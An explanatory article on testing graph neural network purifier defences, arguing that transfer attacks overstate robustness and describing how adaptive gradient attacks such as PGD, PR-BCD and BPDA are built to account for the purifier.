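# Adaptive attacks on graph purifiers: testing graph neural network defences against attackers who know them

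## What is a graph purifier, and what is it meant to stop?

A graph purifier is a defence for graph neural networks (GNNs), machine-learning models that classify the members of a network partly by their connections. An attacker can make a GNN give wrong answers by adding or deleting a few of those connections. A purifier is meant to undo these changes or limit their effect by removing, reweighting or rebuilding connections.

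Many networks contain people with a reason to cheat. The survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2020) describes how fraudsters could fake links to high-credit customers to get past a credit-scoring model, and how spammers could create fake followers to spread false news further. Researchers usually test on a lower-stakes task, sorting scientific papers by topic in a citation network.

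### How a GNN classifies a node

A graph consists of nodes and edges that join pairs of nodes. In a citation network, each node is a paper and each edge is a citation, whose direction researchers usually ignore. Two matrices describe the graph. The adjacency matrix $A$ has one row and one column per node, with a 1 where an edge joins two nodes and a 0 elsewhere. Each row of the feature matrix $X$ describes one node. If the node is a paper, each column stands for a word, and the entry records whether the paper contains it. In node classification, only some nodes have a label, such as a topic, and the model has to predict the labels of the rest.

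Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, introduced what is now the standard model for the task, the graph convolutional network (GCN). Each of its layers computes

$$H^{(l+1)} = \sigma\left(\tilde D^{-1/2}\,\tilde A\,\tilde D^{-1/2}\,H^{(l)}\,W^{(l)}\right), \qquad \tilde A = A + I .$$

Here $H^{(l)}$ holds the description of every node at layer $l$, starting with $H^{(0)} = X$. The matrix $W^{(l)}$ contains the learned weights, and $\sigma$ is a non-linear function, usually one that replaces negative numbers with zero. Adding the identity matrix $I$ links each node to itself, and the diagonal matrix $\tilde D$ counts each node's links, including the one to itself.

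A layer replaces each node's description with a weighted sum of its own description and those of its neighbours, then applies the learned weights. Neighbour $j$ has weight $1/\sqrt{d_i d_j}$ in the sum for node $i$, where $d$ is the count in $\tilde D$. A neighbour with many links counts for less than one with few, and a node with few links depends heavily on each of them. Most GCNs have two layers, so a prediction draws on nodes up to two steps away.

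This averaging helps because of homophily, the tendency of edges to join nodes of the same class or with similar features. Papers mostly cite papers on their own topic, so a paper's neighbours are evidence about its label. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) is a plain neural network that uses $X$ and ignores $A$. It classifies nodes in an untouched graph less accurately than a GCN, but changes to the edges can't affect it, so it is a useful baseline for defences.

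Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2023), in *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, re-examined seven popular defences on the two citation networks that the literature uses most:

| | Cora ML | Citeseer |
|---|---|---|
| Nodes | 2,485 | 2,110 |
| Edges | 5,069 | 3,668 |
| Word features | 1,433 | 3,703 |
| Classes | 7 | 6 |
| Average number of neighbours | 4.08 | 3.48 |
| Share of edges within one class | 80.4% | 73.6% |

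Results reported under the same name, such as Cora ML, may come from different graphs. *Are All Edges Necessary?* (Gu, Li and Chen, 2022) lists a graph with exactly these 2,485 nodes and 5,069 edges as "Cora", and uses "Cora-ml" for a different one with 2,810 nodes and 7,981 edges. Kipf and Welling's Cora has 2,708 nodes and 5,429 edges; the 2,485-node version keeps only its largest connected piece.

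### How one edge can change a label

A toy example shows where the weakness lies. Suppose each paper is about one of two topics, neural networks or theory. Paper P contains the words "convergence" and "experiment", which are common in both topics, and its only link is to paper Q. Paper Q is a neural-network paper that contains "convergence" and "neuron" and has three links in total. Paper R is a theory paper that contains "complexity" and "proof" and has one link, to another theory paper. Suppose training has given "neuron" a weight of +1, "complexity" −1 and every other word 0. A positive total means neural networks, and a negative total means theory.

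With one layer of averaging, P's own words contribute nothing and Q contributes $1/\sqrt{2 \times 4} \approx 0.35$. The total is positive, so the model correctly files P under neural networks. An attacker then adds one false citation between P and R, which raises both their counts to three. Q now contributes $1/\sqrt{3 \times 4} \approx 0.29$, while R contributes $-1/\sqrt{3 \times 3} \approx -0.33$. R outweighs Q only because it has fewer links. The total falls to about −0.04 and the model files P under theory, although the attacker hasn't changed P's text or the model's weights.

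Trained networks are about this fragile for a sizeable minority of nodes. In *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, Ngo, Alom and colleagues (2026) attacked undefended GCNs on Cora, targeting 50 correctly classified nodes at a time. Their strongest attack caused 32% of the targets to be misclassified with a single change per target. A crude baseline that picks edges by node degree and features, without using a model, caused 13% to be misclassified.

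### The attacker's problem

The first study of such attacks on graphs with node features came from Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data*. Their attack, Nettack, can change both edges and features. Most later work on defences considers edges alone, and for edges the attacker's problem takes this form:

$$\max_{A' \in \Phi(A)} \; \ell_{\text{attack}}\big(f_{\theta^*}(A', X),\, y\big).$$

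The function $f$ is the network with trained parameters $\theta^*$, $y$ denotes the true labels, and the attacker's loss $\ell_{\text{attack}}$ grows as the predictions get worse. The attacker searches $\Phi(A)$, the set of all graphs the attacker can make from the original, for the altered graph $A'$ that maximises this loss. The perturbation is the set of changed edges.

The attacker may add or delete at most $\Delta$ edges, a limit called the budget. This means that $\|A' - A\|_0 \le 2\Delta$, where the left-hand side counts the entries in which the two matrices differ. The limit is $2\Delta$ because each undirected edge appears twice in the matrix. Researchers often state the budget as a share of the graph's edges. On Cora ML, a 5% budget allows 253 changes, out of roughly 3.1 million pairs of nodes that the attacker could connect or disconnect.

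Zügner and colleagues thought a budget alone was too weak a constraint, because even a few changes can look odd, so they also required the altered graph to keep nearly the same distribution of links per node. Mujkanovic and colleagues dropped this requirement because earlier experiments had found that it hardly weakens an attack, and because they saw no clear connection between this graph-wide distribution and the class of any one node.

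The parameters $\theta^*$ can come from two different graphs, and the choice separates two kinds of attack. In an evasion attack the network has already learned from the clean graph, and its parameters stay fixed:

$$\theta^* = \arg\min_\theta \ell_{\text{train}}\big(f_\theta(A, X), y\big).$$

In a poisoning attack the attacker changes the graph first, and the network then trains on the result:

$$\theta^* = \arg\min_\theta \ell_{\text{train}}\big(f_\theta(A', X), y\big).$$

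Poisoning is the harder problem to solve, because training on each candidate graph gives a new network. Whether poisoning or evasion is more realistic depends on how people use the model. In citation networks, the unlabelled papers are usually in the graph during training, and Zügner and colleagues argued that an attacker there must expect the model to be retrained. Evasion is more realistic when people apply an already trained model to new nodes or graphs.

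Attacks also differ in their targets. A global attack uses a single altered graph to lower accuracy across the whole test set. A local attack is meant to change the prediction for one chosen node. Its budget is usually a percentage of that node's degree, or number of neighbours, so a 70% budget allows seven changes for a node with ten neighbours.

Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker has the model, its parameters and the data. A grey-box attacker has the data, including the training labels, but not the trained model, and so must train a substitute, called a surrogate, to work out the attack. A black-box attacker has neither the trained model nor the labels and can at most query the model. Recent work on purifiers sometimes covers more than one of these settings. For instance, *Let Prompts Bridge Defense Knowledge* (2026) includes both a grey-box global poisoning attack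 and a white-box attack in which the attacker knows every detail of the defence.

### Cleaning the graph

In *Adversarial Examples on Graph Data*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2019) proposed a purifier that, before training, deletes every edge between two nodes with no features in common. They based this rule on what they saw attacks do. In one case, they ran Nettack against a paper with three neighbours, and it deleted the link to a paper with a similar vocabulary and added links to two papers that shared no words with the target. They measured similarity by the Jaccard score, the number of words both papers contain divided by the number that at least one contains. The deleted link scored 0.113, which is low but well above the added links' score of zero.

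In another experiment, Wu and colleagues let training adjust the weights of the edges in an attacked graph. An ordinary GCN had misclassified the target with a confidence of 0.998. With adjustable edge weights, the network classified it correctly with a confidence of 0.912, and most of the edges between dissimilar papers received low weights. Deleting such edges seemed likely to have the same effect without any extra parameters.

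Attackers favour these edges because a new edge brings the neighbour's entire row of features into the average, whereas changing one word affects only one column. The most useful neighbour for pulling a node towards the wrong class is one with very different features. Jin and colleagues found the same pattern in Metattack, a global poisoning attack. With a budget of 5% of the Cora graph's 5,069 edges, it added 226 edges and deleted 27. Most of the new edges joined papers with dissimilar features and different labels.

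Homophily makes the defence plausible. If genuine citations mostly join similar papers and false ones mostly join dissimilar papers, a similarity threshold will delete many false edges and few real ones. In the toy example, P and Q share the word "convergence", while P and R share no words. The rule deletes the false link between P and R, which returns P's score to 0.35 and restores the correct label.

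The first results were encouraging. On an untouched Cora graph the deletion step barely moved accuracy, from 80.9% to 80.7%. Wu and colleagues then ran Nettack against 40 chosen nodes. The undefended GCN classified 2.5% of them correctly after the attack, and the GCN with the deletion step 60%. Jin and colleagues saw a similar pattern in the global setting:

| Edges changed by Metattack (Cora) | Undefended GCN | GCN with edge deletion |
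|---|---|---|
| 0% | 83.1% | 82.4% |
| 5% | 76.7% | 81.0% |
| 25% | 38.4% | 64.6% |

Neither Nettack nor Metattack accounted for the deletion rule in these experiments, so the figures are for an attacker who does not know the defence exists.

The rule has limits even against that attacker. It needs node features, which some graphs lack, and it can delete real edges, since papers sometimes cite work with a very different vocabulary. Gu and colleagues, who trace the term "graph purification" to the survey by Jin and colleagues, are particularly concerned about losing real edges. A defender usually cannot tell whether anyone has attacked the graph, and most graphs are clean, so in their view a purifier must above all preserve accuracy on clean graphs.

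*Are LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks Robust against Poisoning Attacks?* (2026) uses the same idea but replaces word overlap with embeddings, which are numerical summaries of text produced by a language model. It deletes edges between nodes whose embeddings are too far apart. On two citation datasets, poisoned models with this step were significantly more accurate than those without it.

Deleting edges beforehand is only one way to purify a graph. Defences can intervene at three points:

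- **Before the network.** The defence cleans the graph and hands the result to an ordinary classifier. Wu and colleagues' rule works this way. So does the purifier of Lee and Park (2026), in *Self-supervised Adversarial Purification for Graph Neural Networks*, a separate neural network trained to recover the original edges, which can sit in front of any GNN classifier.
- **During training.** The defence treats the adjacency matrix as something to learn. Pro-GNN, the best-known example, alternates between updating the network's weights and updating the edges, and steers the edges towards properties that clean graphs tend to have.
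- **Inside the network.** The graph stays as it is, but the layers give suspicious edges less weight when they average. GNNGuard does this by comparing the descriptions of neighbouring nodes at each layer.

Jin and colleagues use "purification" for cleaning and graph learning, and put reweighting in a separate category. A broader sense that covers all three is more convenient for studying attacks, because all three act on the graph's structure and leave the attacker with the same task of finding harmful edges that the defence will let through.

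### What a test can establish

To test a purifier, a researcher needs altered graphs. The easier way to get them is a transfer attack, in which the researcher computes a perturbation against a surrogate, usually an undefended GCN, and then applies it to the defended model. Perturbations often transfer between models. Nettack relies on this, since it works on a simplified GCN, and Zügner and colleagues showed that the resulting graphs also mislead other kinds of model.

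An adaptive attack is designed and optimised against the complete defence, including the purifier. In the toy example, an adaptive attacker would know that the purifier will delete the false link from P to R, and would look instead for a theory paper that contains the word "convergence". The deletion rule would not remove a link to that paper, and if the paper has as few links as R, the false link would do the same damage.

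An attack on a graph purifier is adaptive only if it takes the purifier into account. Even if an attacker has white-box access to an undefended GCN and knows its every parameter, a perturbation computed on that GCN alone is a transfer attack when used against a purifier. Mujkanovic and colleagues call an attack non-adaptive if it is designed without knowledge of any change made to the model. Their own adaptive attacks assume perfect knowledge of the model, the parameters, the data and all defensive measures.

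The distinction matters because of what an attack can prove. The robustness of a model at a given budget is its accuracy under the worst perturbation that the budget allows. Nobody can try every perturbation, so this number has to be bracketed:

$$\text{certified accuracy} \;\le\; \text{worst-case accuracy} \;\le\; \text{accuracy under the strongest attack found}.$$

An attack gives an upper bound on worst-case accuracy. If some set of 253 edge changes lowers accuracy to 60%, the worst case is 60% or lower, and a better attack might lower it to 40%. A certificate is a proof that no perturbation within the budget can change a given prediction. Certificates give a lower bound, because if they cover the correct predictions for 30% of the test nodes, no attack within the budget can push accuracy below 30%.

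A transfer attack also gives a valid upper bound on worst-case accuracy, but the bound may be far from the true value because the perturbation was chosen to do the most harm to a different model. If a purifier filters out the perturbation, accuracy stays high, but the test has covered only the narrow set of changes that an attacker would make without knowing about the purifier.

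## Why do perturbations made for another model overstate a purifier's robustness?

A transfer attack can only err in the defence's favour. Write $f$ for the complete defence, purifier and classifier together, and $g$ for the surrogate. The attacker looks for

$$A'_g = \arg\max_{A' \in \Phi(A)} \ell_{\text{attack}}\big(g(A', X),\, y\big),$$

and the researcher reports the accuracy of $f$ on $A'_g$. Since $A'_g$ is one of the graphs in $\Phi(A)$,

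$$\text{accuracy of } f \text{ on } A'_g \;\ge\; \min_{A' \in \Phi(A)} \text{accuracy of } f \text{ on } A'.$$

The two sides are equal only if the transferred graph is also the worst one for $f$; otherwise, the test overstates robustness.

How much these perturbations overstate robustness depends on how differently $f$ and $g$ respond to the same edges. If $f$ were a second GCN with slightly different weights, the overstatement would probably be small. But a purifier is designed to respond differently to the edges that mislead a GCN. The better it does this, the less a researcher can learn about the purifier's worst case from a graph built to fool a GCN.

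### Filters fitted to one attack

Many purifiers are designed partly around the attack used to test them. Mujkanovic and colleagues noticed that developers often look for a property that separates an attack's false edges from real ones, then build a filter on that property. Often they examine only one attack's edges, such as Nettack's. Wu and colleagues, for example, based their deletion rule partly on Nettack's edges and then tested it against Nettack.

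SVD-GCN, a purifier from 2020, has a similar origin. It uses singular value decomposition to write the adjacency matrix as a sum of simple patterns, then keeps the strongest ones (those that account for the largest shares of the matrix) and discards the rest. Its developers chose this method because Nettack's changes showed up mostly in the weak patterns.

If the test then uses Nettack again, it measures how well the filter fits Nettack, much like judging a statistical model on the data used to fit it. The result is accurate for Nettack, but a good score was likely from the start.

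Many filters probably leave the attacker with weaker options by ruling out dissimilar neighbours, which do the most damage. But a transfer attack can't measure how much weaker those options are, because it contains few or none of the edges that an informed attacker would use instead.

### How an attack wastes its budget

In an example with invented numbers, a classifier adds up the evidence for a node's true class and labels the node correctly when the total is positive. The node's own features and its four true neighbours together give +5. The attacker may add four edges. Dissimilar neighbours count −2 each, but the purifier deletes every edge to them and keeps the edges to the true neighbours. The most harmful neighbours that pass the filter count −1.3 each.

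| Edges added | Total without purifier | Total with purifier |
|---|---|---|
| None | +5 | +5 |
| Four dissimilar neighbours (surrogate attack) | −3 | +5 |
| Four neighbours that pass the filter (informed attack) | −0.2 | −0.2 |

The surrogate attack uses its whole budget on edges that the purifier removes, so the researcher has in effect tested the defence on the clean graph. The informed attack does less harm to an undefended model, with a total of −0.2 instead of −3, but all of its edges remain after purification.

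An attack computed on the surrogate would not find the second set of edges, because on an undefended model a neighbour worth −2 is always a better choice than one worth −1.3, and a citation network has plenty of dissimilar papers. With a bigger budget, the attack would add more dissimilar neighbours, the purifier would delete them too, and the total would stay at +5, so accuracy plotted against budget would be a flat line.

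The purifier in the example forces an informed attacker to add one extra edge. Without it, three edges are enough to cause an error, since 5 − 6 = −1. With it, the attacker needs four, because three would leave the total at +1.1. The transfer test overstates this gain by suggesting that no number of edges would be enough. A filter can also pass this test without being perfect. If it deleted only two of the four dissimilar neighbours, the total would be +1 and the label would still be right.

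When Mujkanovic and colleagues attacked SVD-GCN, Nettack in its usual form worked poorly because it used its budget on edges that the low-rank step filtered out. Their successful attacks on SVD-GCN relied heavily on adding links to nodes that already had many neighbours. Against GNNGuard, deleting edges was unusually effective. Because the defences have such different weaknesses, one set of edge changes is unlikely to be the worst case for all of them.

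### When a direct attack fails too

An attacker who accounts for the purifier can still fail if the attack relies on gradients, as most strong attacks do. For each pair of nodes, the gradient estimates how much the attacker's loss would change if the pair's entry in $A$ changed slightly, and the attack flips the most promising pairs. If the purifier makes these estimates zero, unstable or uninformative, the attack flips the wrong pairs, and accuracy stays high even though other flips would lower it.

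In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) used the name "obfuscated gradients" for cases where a defence's own design causes this problem, and described three forms. Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, for instance because one step of the defence is a yes-or-no decision. Stochastic gradients change from run to run because the defence uses randomness. Vanishing or exploding gradients shrink towards zero or grow very large over a long chain of computations.

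Several graph defences have gradients of this sort. In SVD-GCN, a small change to the graph can greatly alter the patterns that the decomposition finds, and Mujkanovic and colleagues found the resulting gradients too unstable to be of much use. Soft-Median-GDC gives less weight to neighbours far from the median of their neighbourhood. It computes these weights only for a node's existing neighbours, so the gradient is zero for many of the edges that an attacker might add.

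A zero gradient is sometimes correct. Wu and colleagues' rule depends only on the two nodes' features, so an edge it deletes has no effect whatever else the attacker does. The zero gradient for that edge is accurate and steers the attack towards edges that survive. Mujkanovic and colleagues could run gradient attacks on this defence without adapting them. GNNGuard's threshold is harder to deal with because, from the second layer on, it compares descriptions that depend on the surrounding graph. An edge that falls below the threshold now may pass it after other edges change, and the zero gradient does not reflect this possibility.

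Attackers have ways to repair or replace bad gradients, but first they have to notice them. Athalye and colleagues listed five warning signs:

- An attack that takes a single step does better than one that takes many.
- An attack without access to the model's gradients does better than one with access.
- Random search finds errors that the gradient attack misses.
- A larger budget doesn't make the attack more successful.
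- Even an unlimited budget doesn't bring accuracy down to zero.

Each sign suggests that the attack is weak, since a well-designed attack with more information or more freedom should do at least as well as one with less. But an attack that shows none of the signs may still be weak. Athalye and colleagues warned that the list might not cover every case, but other researchers began to use it as a sufficient test. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, studied image defences that inject random noise into the network and concluded that the five signs are not a conclusive test.

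### What happened in image recognition

Researchers studying image classifiers met both problems several years earlier. In that field the attacker makes small changes to an image's pixels instead of a graph's edges, but the logic of testing a defence is the same.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) examined ten methods for detecting altered images. One method trained the classifier to put altered images in an extra class. On handwritten digits, it caught 98.5% of the attacks made for the undefended model. When Carlini and Wagner attacked the defended model directly, every attack succeeded, and the average change to the image had to be only about 10% larger.

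Another of the ten, which blurs the image slightly before classification, is close to a purifier. The blur undid 80% of the weaker attacks made without knowledge of it. But when Carlini and Wagner treated the blur as one more layer of the network and attacked the two together, they needed no larger changes to the image than before.

Carlini and Wagner also showed that a supposed sign of an attack can be misleading. An earlier study had found that altered digits differ from natural ones in certain statistical components. They traced the difference to the image borders, which are almost always blank in that dataset until the usual attacks leave faint marks there. The difference disappeared in a dataset of colour photographs. An attacker who knew of the test could evade it by leaving the borders unchanged.

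One defence withstood their first direct attack. It ran each image through the network many times with random parts switched off and flagged the image if the answers varied. The first attack combined the classifier and the detector in one formula that was hard to optimise, and the defence still caught 60% of the altered images. With a different loss function, the attack succeeded 98% of the time, although it had to change the images considerably more than an attack on an undefended network. The defence would have looked much stronger than it was if they had stopped after the first attempt.

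A year later, Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. The developers had argued that these defences could withstand a fully informed attacker. Seven of the nine relied on obfuscated gradients, and the team broke six of those completely and one partially.

PixelDefend, one of the six, purifies images by using a model of natural images to move each input towards a more probable one nearby. Its developers reported 46% accuracy under attack. They dismissed an attack on the whole system because computing gradients through the purifier seemed too difficult and computationally demanding. Athalye and colleagues approximated the gradients instead, and accuracy fell to 9%.

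A transfer attack can sometimes be the more revealing test, as it was for another defence from the same group. That defence recoded pixel values in discrete steps, and its developers measured 80% accuracy under their own direct attack. Images perturbed to fool another model lowered accuracy to 67%, a clear sign that the direct attack was weak. A better direct attack lowered it to 30%.

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that the share of new defences tested with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They circumvented all thirteen of the recent defences they examined, although almost all of these had already undergone such tests.

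One defence deliberately ruined the gradient by keeping only the largest signals in each layer of the network. Its developers used transfer attacks as their strongest gradient-free test and reported 50% accuracy for their best version. Tramèr and colleagues estimated a usable gradient by averaging over 20,000 random changes to the image, and accuracy fell to 0.16%. They noted that even two networks with the same architecture can differ greatly internally if they start from different random weights. In their experience, the best transfer attacks usually succeed less than half the time, so such attacks can rarely disprove a claim of 50% accuracy or less.

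ME-Net comes closer to graph purification. It randomly drops pixels and rebuilds the image with matrix methods, one of which, like SVD-GCN, discards small singular values. Its developers tested it with adaptive attacks and concluded that it was robust, but those attacks did not properly account for the random choice of pixels. When Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over 40 random choices at each step, the accuracy of one version fell from 35% to 15%.

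An adaptive attack can also waste its budget. Another of the thirteen defences has a separate detector for each class and checks each prediction with the detector for the predicted class, so an attacker has to fool only that one. The developers' attack tried to fool the detectors for all the wrong classes at once. Tramèr and colleagues targeted one class at a time and reduced accuracy from 30% to 11%.

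The image results show that competent researchers, including some who tried to attack their own defences, repeatedly reported far more robustness than their defences had. These results can't establish that any particular graph purifier is weak, because attacking a graph differs from attacking an image. Edges are either present or absent, and each change can affect many nodes.

### The record for graph defences

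Graph researchers were slow to adopt adaptive testing. Mujkanovic and colleagues surveyed 49 defences published at major conferences and in journals up to 2022 and found that almost none had faced an adaptive attack. They classified 11 of the 49 as improving the graph and another 15 as adjusting edge weights inside the network, so about half are purifiers in the broad sense.

Transfer attacks were so common in this literature that authors often didn't mention using them. Most took their perturbations from Nettack or Metattack, which both target a simplified GCN. Others wrote only that they used projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard method that takes repeated gradient steps and brings the perturbation back within the allowed budget after each one. Mujkanovic and colleagues concluded that these authors had almost certainly run PGD on an ordinary GCN and transferred the result. A reader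 who saw "PGD" in a results table could easily have assumed that the attack targeted the defence itself.

There were exceptions, and they resemble the weak adaptive tests that Tramèr and colleagues found. SVD-GCN's developers started from the edges that Nettack had changed and altered these changes so that their strongest patterns matched those of the clean graph, which made the purifier less likely to remove them. SVD-GCN proved vulnerable to this attack. However, the attack produces a matrix full of fractional values, which no attacker could create by adding and deleting edges. Even with this extra freedom, it did less damage than the later attack by Mujkanovic and colleagues, which kept to the budget.

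The original evaluation of Soft-Median-GDC included gradient attacks, such as PGD, run directly on the defence. Mujkanovic and colleagues still lowered the estimate of its robustness, partly by restoring gradients for edges not yet in the graph.

### The case for a common surrogate

Researchers have used transfer attacks to compare models on equal terms, not just for convenience. In *Reliable Graph Neural Networks via Robust Aggregation*, Geisler, Zügner and Günnemann (2020) computed their attacks on a surrogate GCN and applied the same altered graphs to every model they compared. They argued that this prevented any model from gaining an advantage by hiding its gradient and ensured that all models faced exactly the same changed edges.

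If researchers run a standard attack directly on each model, the model with the least useful gradient may appear the most robust. One image defence, for example, scored 80% under a direct attack but 67% under a transferred one.

Testing a purifier and an undefended GCN on the same perturbed edges doesn't ensure a fair comparison. If the surrogate is also a GCN, the edges were chosen to attack a near copy of the undefended model, whereas the purifier was built to differ from that kind of model. Only the undefended GCN is tested close to its worst case, so the purifier's advantage looks larger than it is.

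The same paper contains the data to check this, because Geisler and colleagues also computed certificates, which don't depend on any particular attack. They counted the share of nodes that a model classifies correctly and that provably keep their label under a given number of added and deleted edges, and summed these shares over many combinations of the two numbers. A higher total means more certified robustness. The results for Cora ML include the Soft Medoid GDC, their own defence, which replaces the usual averaging of neighbours with a method that is less sensitive to outliers:

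| Model | Share of transferred Nettack attacks that fail | Certified robustness (summed shares) |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended GCN | 18% | 1.84 |
| Wu and colleagues' edge deletion | 26% | 0.86 |
| RGCN (treats node descriptions as uncertain) | 35% | 1.46 |
| SVD-GCN | 64% | 0.84 |
| Soft Medoid GDC (most robust setting) | 62% | 5.60 |

SVD-GCN has the best score in the table under the transferred attack but the worst certified robustness, less than half that of the undefended GCN. Geisler and colleagues noted that its developers had designed it specifically to counter Nettack. Its advantage over the undefended GCN nearly disappeared when the transferred attack was PGD. With 10% of edges changed, SVD-GCN reached 73.6% accuracy and the undefended GCN reached 72.4%.

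The certificates alone are not conclusive. They apply to a smoothed version of each model, which takes a majority vote over many randomly altered copies of the graph. SVD-GCN may just perform poorly under that random noise. A low certificate also doesn't prove that a successful attack exists, although the later adaptive attack proved this for SVD-GCN.

A researcher can keep the benefit of a surrogate without relying on it alone by running both transferred and direct attacks and reporting the lowest accuracy that any of them reaches. A defence with a useless gradient then gets less protection from it, because the transferred attacks still count. Mujkanovic and colleagues followed this rule at each budget. They also compared the sources of the strongest global attacks on the seven defences and an undefended GCN, under both evasion and poisoning. In 15 of these 16 cases, the attack made for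 the model itself did more damage than any attack transferred from another model.

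## How is an attack built that takes the purifier into account?

An adaptive attacker searches the same set of graphs as a transfer attacker, but measures the damage on the complete defence. There are too many combinations of flips (added or deleted edges) to try all of them, so most attacks use gradients to find promising ones. Using gradients is awkward even without a purifier, because a gradient describes the effect of a small change and an edge can only be present or absent.

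### Projected gradient descent on a graph

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Topology Attack and Defense for Graph Neural Networks*, got around this by allowing fractional edges during the search. Each pair of nodes $i, j$ has a number $P_{ij}$ between 0 and 1, and the attacker runs the model on the graph

$$(A \oplus P)_{ij} = A_{ij} + (1 - 2A_{ij})\,P_{ij}.$$

The entry rises from 0 to $P_{ij}$ if the pair has no edge, and falls from 1 to $1 - P_{ij}$ if it has one. The attacker later treats $P_{ij}$ as the probability of flipping that pair.

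Write $p$ for the list of these numbers, with each pair counted once. In every round, a gradient step raises the entries that increase the attacker's loss, and a projection $\Pi$ brings the total back within the budget $\Delta$:

$$p^{(t)} = \Pi\Big(p^{(t-1)} + \alpha_t\, \nabla_p\, \ell_{\text{attack}}\big(f(A \oplus p^{(t-1)}, X),\, y\big)\Big).$$

The step size is $\alpha_t$. In an adaptive attack, $f$ is the purifier and classifier together, so the purifier processes the fractional graph in every round and the gradient includes its effect on each edge.

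The projection finds the nearest list of numbers that all lie between 0 and 1 and add up to at most $\Delta$. Xu and colleagues showed that this takes only subtraction and clipping, where clipping replaces negative numbers with 0 and numbers above 1 with 1:

$$\Pi(a) = \begin{cases} \text{clip}(a) & \text{if the clipped entries sum to at most } \Delta, \\ \text{clip}(a - \mu) & \text{otherwise, with } \mu > 0 \text{ chosen so that they sum to exactly } \Delta. \end{cases}$$

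Suppose the budget is two flips and there are four candidates. After a gradient step, their values are 1.3, 0.9, 0.6 and −0.1. Clipping alone gives 1, 0.9, 0.6 and 0, which add up to 2.5. The attacker therefore has to subtract something first, and the right amount is 0.25:

| Candidate flip | After the gradient step | After subtracting 0.25 | After clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1.30 | 1.05 | 1.00 |
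| b | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| c | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| d | −0.10 | −0.35 | 0.00 |
| Sum | | | 2.00 |

Candidate a stays at 1 because its value was far enough above 1, so the whole reduction comes from b and c. With millions of entries, a computer finds $\mu$ by bisection. It tries a value, checks whether the sum is too high or too low, and halves the remaining range.

The entries now sum to 2, so the expected number of flips equals the budget. To get a real graph, the attacker flips each pair with the probability given by its entry. In the example, a is always flipped, and about 23% of draws also flip both b and c, which exceeds the budget. Xu and colleagues discarded such draws and kept the most damaging of the rest.

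With few draws, the samples can all be invalid. In *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale*, Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues (2021) prevented this by including one candidate that flips the $\Delta$ pairs with the largest values, here a and b. Mujkanovic and colleagues collected 100 graphs that obey the budget and kept the one with the highest attack loss. Against an undefended GCN, they ran 200 rounds of gradient steps before sampling.

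Sampling matters because a fractional graph can be more harmful than any real graph near it. A hundred new edges with weight 0.01 use the same budget as one full edge, but no attacker can add an edge with a fractional weight. Geisler and colleagues recommend monitoring the gap in loss between the fractional and sampled graphs. If the loss drops sharply after sampling, the optimiser has found a weakness that doesn't exist in real graphs.

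The fast gradient attack (FGA) needs much less computation. It computes one gradient on the clean graph and flips the $\Delta$ pairs with the most promising values. It ignores how each flip changes the value of the others, and Mujkanovic and colleagues found it weak against every defence they tested except SVD-GCN. It is still useful for trying out ideas because it is fast.

### Saving memory on large graphs

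PGD stores a number for every pair of nodes, so its memory use grows with the square of the number of nodes. On PubMed, a citation network with 19,717 papers, an attack needs around 20 GB. For a network of about 169,000 papers, the full table of pairs alone would take 115 GB, although a list of the actual edges fits in 23 MB.

Geisler and colleagues avoided the full table with projected randomised block coordinate descent (PR-BCD). The attacker draws a random block of pairs, larger than the budget, and treats all other pairs as unchanged. Each round then has three steps:

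1. Compute the gradient for the pairs in the block and update their values.
2. Project the values as in PGD.
3. Keep the pairs with substantial values and replace the others with new random pairs.

If fewer than half of the values are non-zero, the attacker replaces all the pairs whose value is zero. Otherwise, the attacker replaces the half of the block with the lowest values. After a set number of rounds, the attacker stops replacing pairs and fine-tunes those that remain. The extra memory depends on the size of the block instead of the square of the number of nodes.

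Most node pairs never enter the block. When Mujkanovic and colleagues used PR-BCD on the 169,000-paper network, their block held a million of the roughly 14 billion pairs, less than 0.01%. The attack can still work because many different edges do similar damage, so the attacker only needs to find enough good ones. On Cora ML, with 10% of edges changed, Geisler and colleagues measured a GCN's accuracy at 64.5% under PR-BCD and 66.2% under ordinary PGD. Block size matters more on larger graphs, but extra rounds can partly make up for a small block.

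The attack needs less memory, but a purifier that builds a full table of node pairs will still run out of memory on large graphs. This is one reason why Mujkanovic and colleagues tested most defences only on small ones.

### Getting a gradient through the purifier

The defence is a function $f(A') = h(R(A'))$, where the purifier $R$ cleans the graph and the classifier $h$ labels the nodes. By the chain rule, its gradient is the classifier's gradient at the cleaned graph multiplied by the derivative of the purifier. If the purifier makes yes-or-no decisions, its derivative is zero almost everywhere and undefined at the threshold. An attacker has several ways to proceed, each suited to a different kind of purifier.

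**Substituting a smooth function on the backward pass.** Computing a gradient takes a forward pass, which produces the prediction, and a backward pass, which works out how each input affected it. The attacker can run the real purifier forwards and use the derivative of a smooth approximation $\tilde R$ backwards:

$$\nabla_{A'}\,\ell \;\approx\; \left(\frac{\partial \tilde R}{\partial A'}\right)^{\!\top} \nabla \ell\big(h(\cdot)\big)\Big|_{R(A')}.$$

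Athalye and colleagues named this technique backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) in their work on image defences. Suppose a purifier deletes every edge whose similarity score $c$ is below 0.1. Raising $c$ from 0.02 to 0.08 changes nothing, so the true derivative is zero. In the backward pass, the attacker could replace the threshold with the S-shaped curve $1/(1+e^{-(c-0.1)/0.05})$. At $c = 0.05$ the forward pass still deletes the edge, but the curve has a slope of about 3.9, so the attacker can see from the gradient that raising the similarity would help. This is useful if the score depends on the surrounding graph and the attacker can raise it with other flips.

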